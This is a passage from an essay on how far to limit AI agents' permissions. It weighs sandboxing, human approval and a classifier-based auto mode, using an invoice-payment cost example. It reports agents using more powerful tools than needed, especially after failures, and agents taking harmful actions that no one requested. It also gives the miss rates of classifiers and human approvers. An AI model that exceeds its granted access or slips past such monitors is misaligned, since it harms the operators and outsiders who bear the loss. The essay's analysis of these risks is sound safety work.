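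Agents do use privileges they don't need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models and found that most sometimes chose a more powerful tool when a less powerful one would have worked. Some models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did this less than 10% of the time overall. The behavior was much more common after a tool failed, so an agent may start using a previously unused permission when something goes wrong.

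### The price of a tighter limit

Once the unused permissions are gone, tighter limits start to have drawbacks. The most direct is lost capability. In Muruaga's tests, agents completed fewer tasks under the limits. In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) recommend "minimum viable containment", the tightest sandbox that still lets the agent do its job. Finding it takes engineering work. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

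Delay and human attention are easier to price. Suppose the invoice company pays $60,000 of invoices a day, and a person must approve everything above the $20,000 cap. If this takes an hour a day at $50 an hour, it costs $12,500 over a year of 250 working days. Raising the cap to $60,000 would save that money but let a compromised Payer take another $40,000 before the daily bank check. On average, the lower cap saves money if such a compromise happens more than 0.31 times a year (12,500 ÷ 40,000), or about once every three years.

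This assumes that the approver catches every false payment. If the approver caught only 13.6% of them, the rate in Anthropic's study, it would save only $5,440 per compromise, and the lower cap would pay for itself only if there were more than two compromises a year. The study involved coding commands, so the rate for invoices could be very different. Still, the company would probably do better to have ordinary code check the purchase orders and send the approver only the few invoices that don't match.

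### The case for broad permissions

People who favour broad permissions can point to the work agents get done when nobody has to keep approving it. Among business customers who adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), although they may have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all coding, often with three or four sessions at once.

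Strict approval can also make a system less safe if it leads people to turn the protection off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and people using the two modes may have been doing different work, but the result fits the evidence on approval fatigue.

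Auto mode still can't guarantee a limit, because its classifier is a model and can make mistakes. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure with auto mode. The engineer with several sessions also goes back to reviewing each action when the work affects other teams.

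Broad permissions make the most sense where mistakes are easy to undo, as in a copy of a program with good backups. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission requests should tell users whether they could undo the action. A company could then save its approvers' attention for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

### Who decides what loss is acceptable?

The Five Eyes agencies, which put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, recommend giving agents more access in stages and taking it back if problems appear. They say system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs a person's approval. They also want each organisation's policies to state who owns the risk.

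An engineer can estimate the worst loss and what it would cost to reduce it, but whoever is responsible for that loss should decide whether to accept it. In the invoice company, that might be the finance director. If the company couldn't survive losing $60,000, the director should keep the lower cap even if the higher one does better on average. To be responsible for the loss, the director also needs the authority to lower the cap or stop the agents.

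The company can accept a risk to its own money, but it has less right to accept one for others. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests in July. Customers and suppliers can negotiate limits in their contracts, while people with no connection to the company have to rely on the law.
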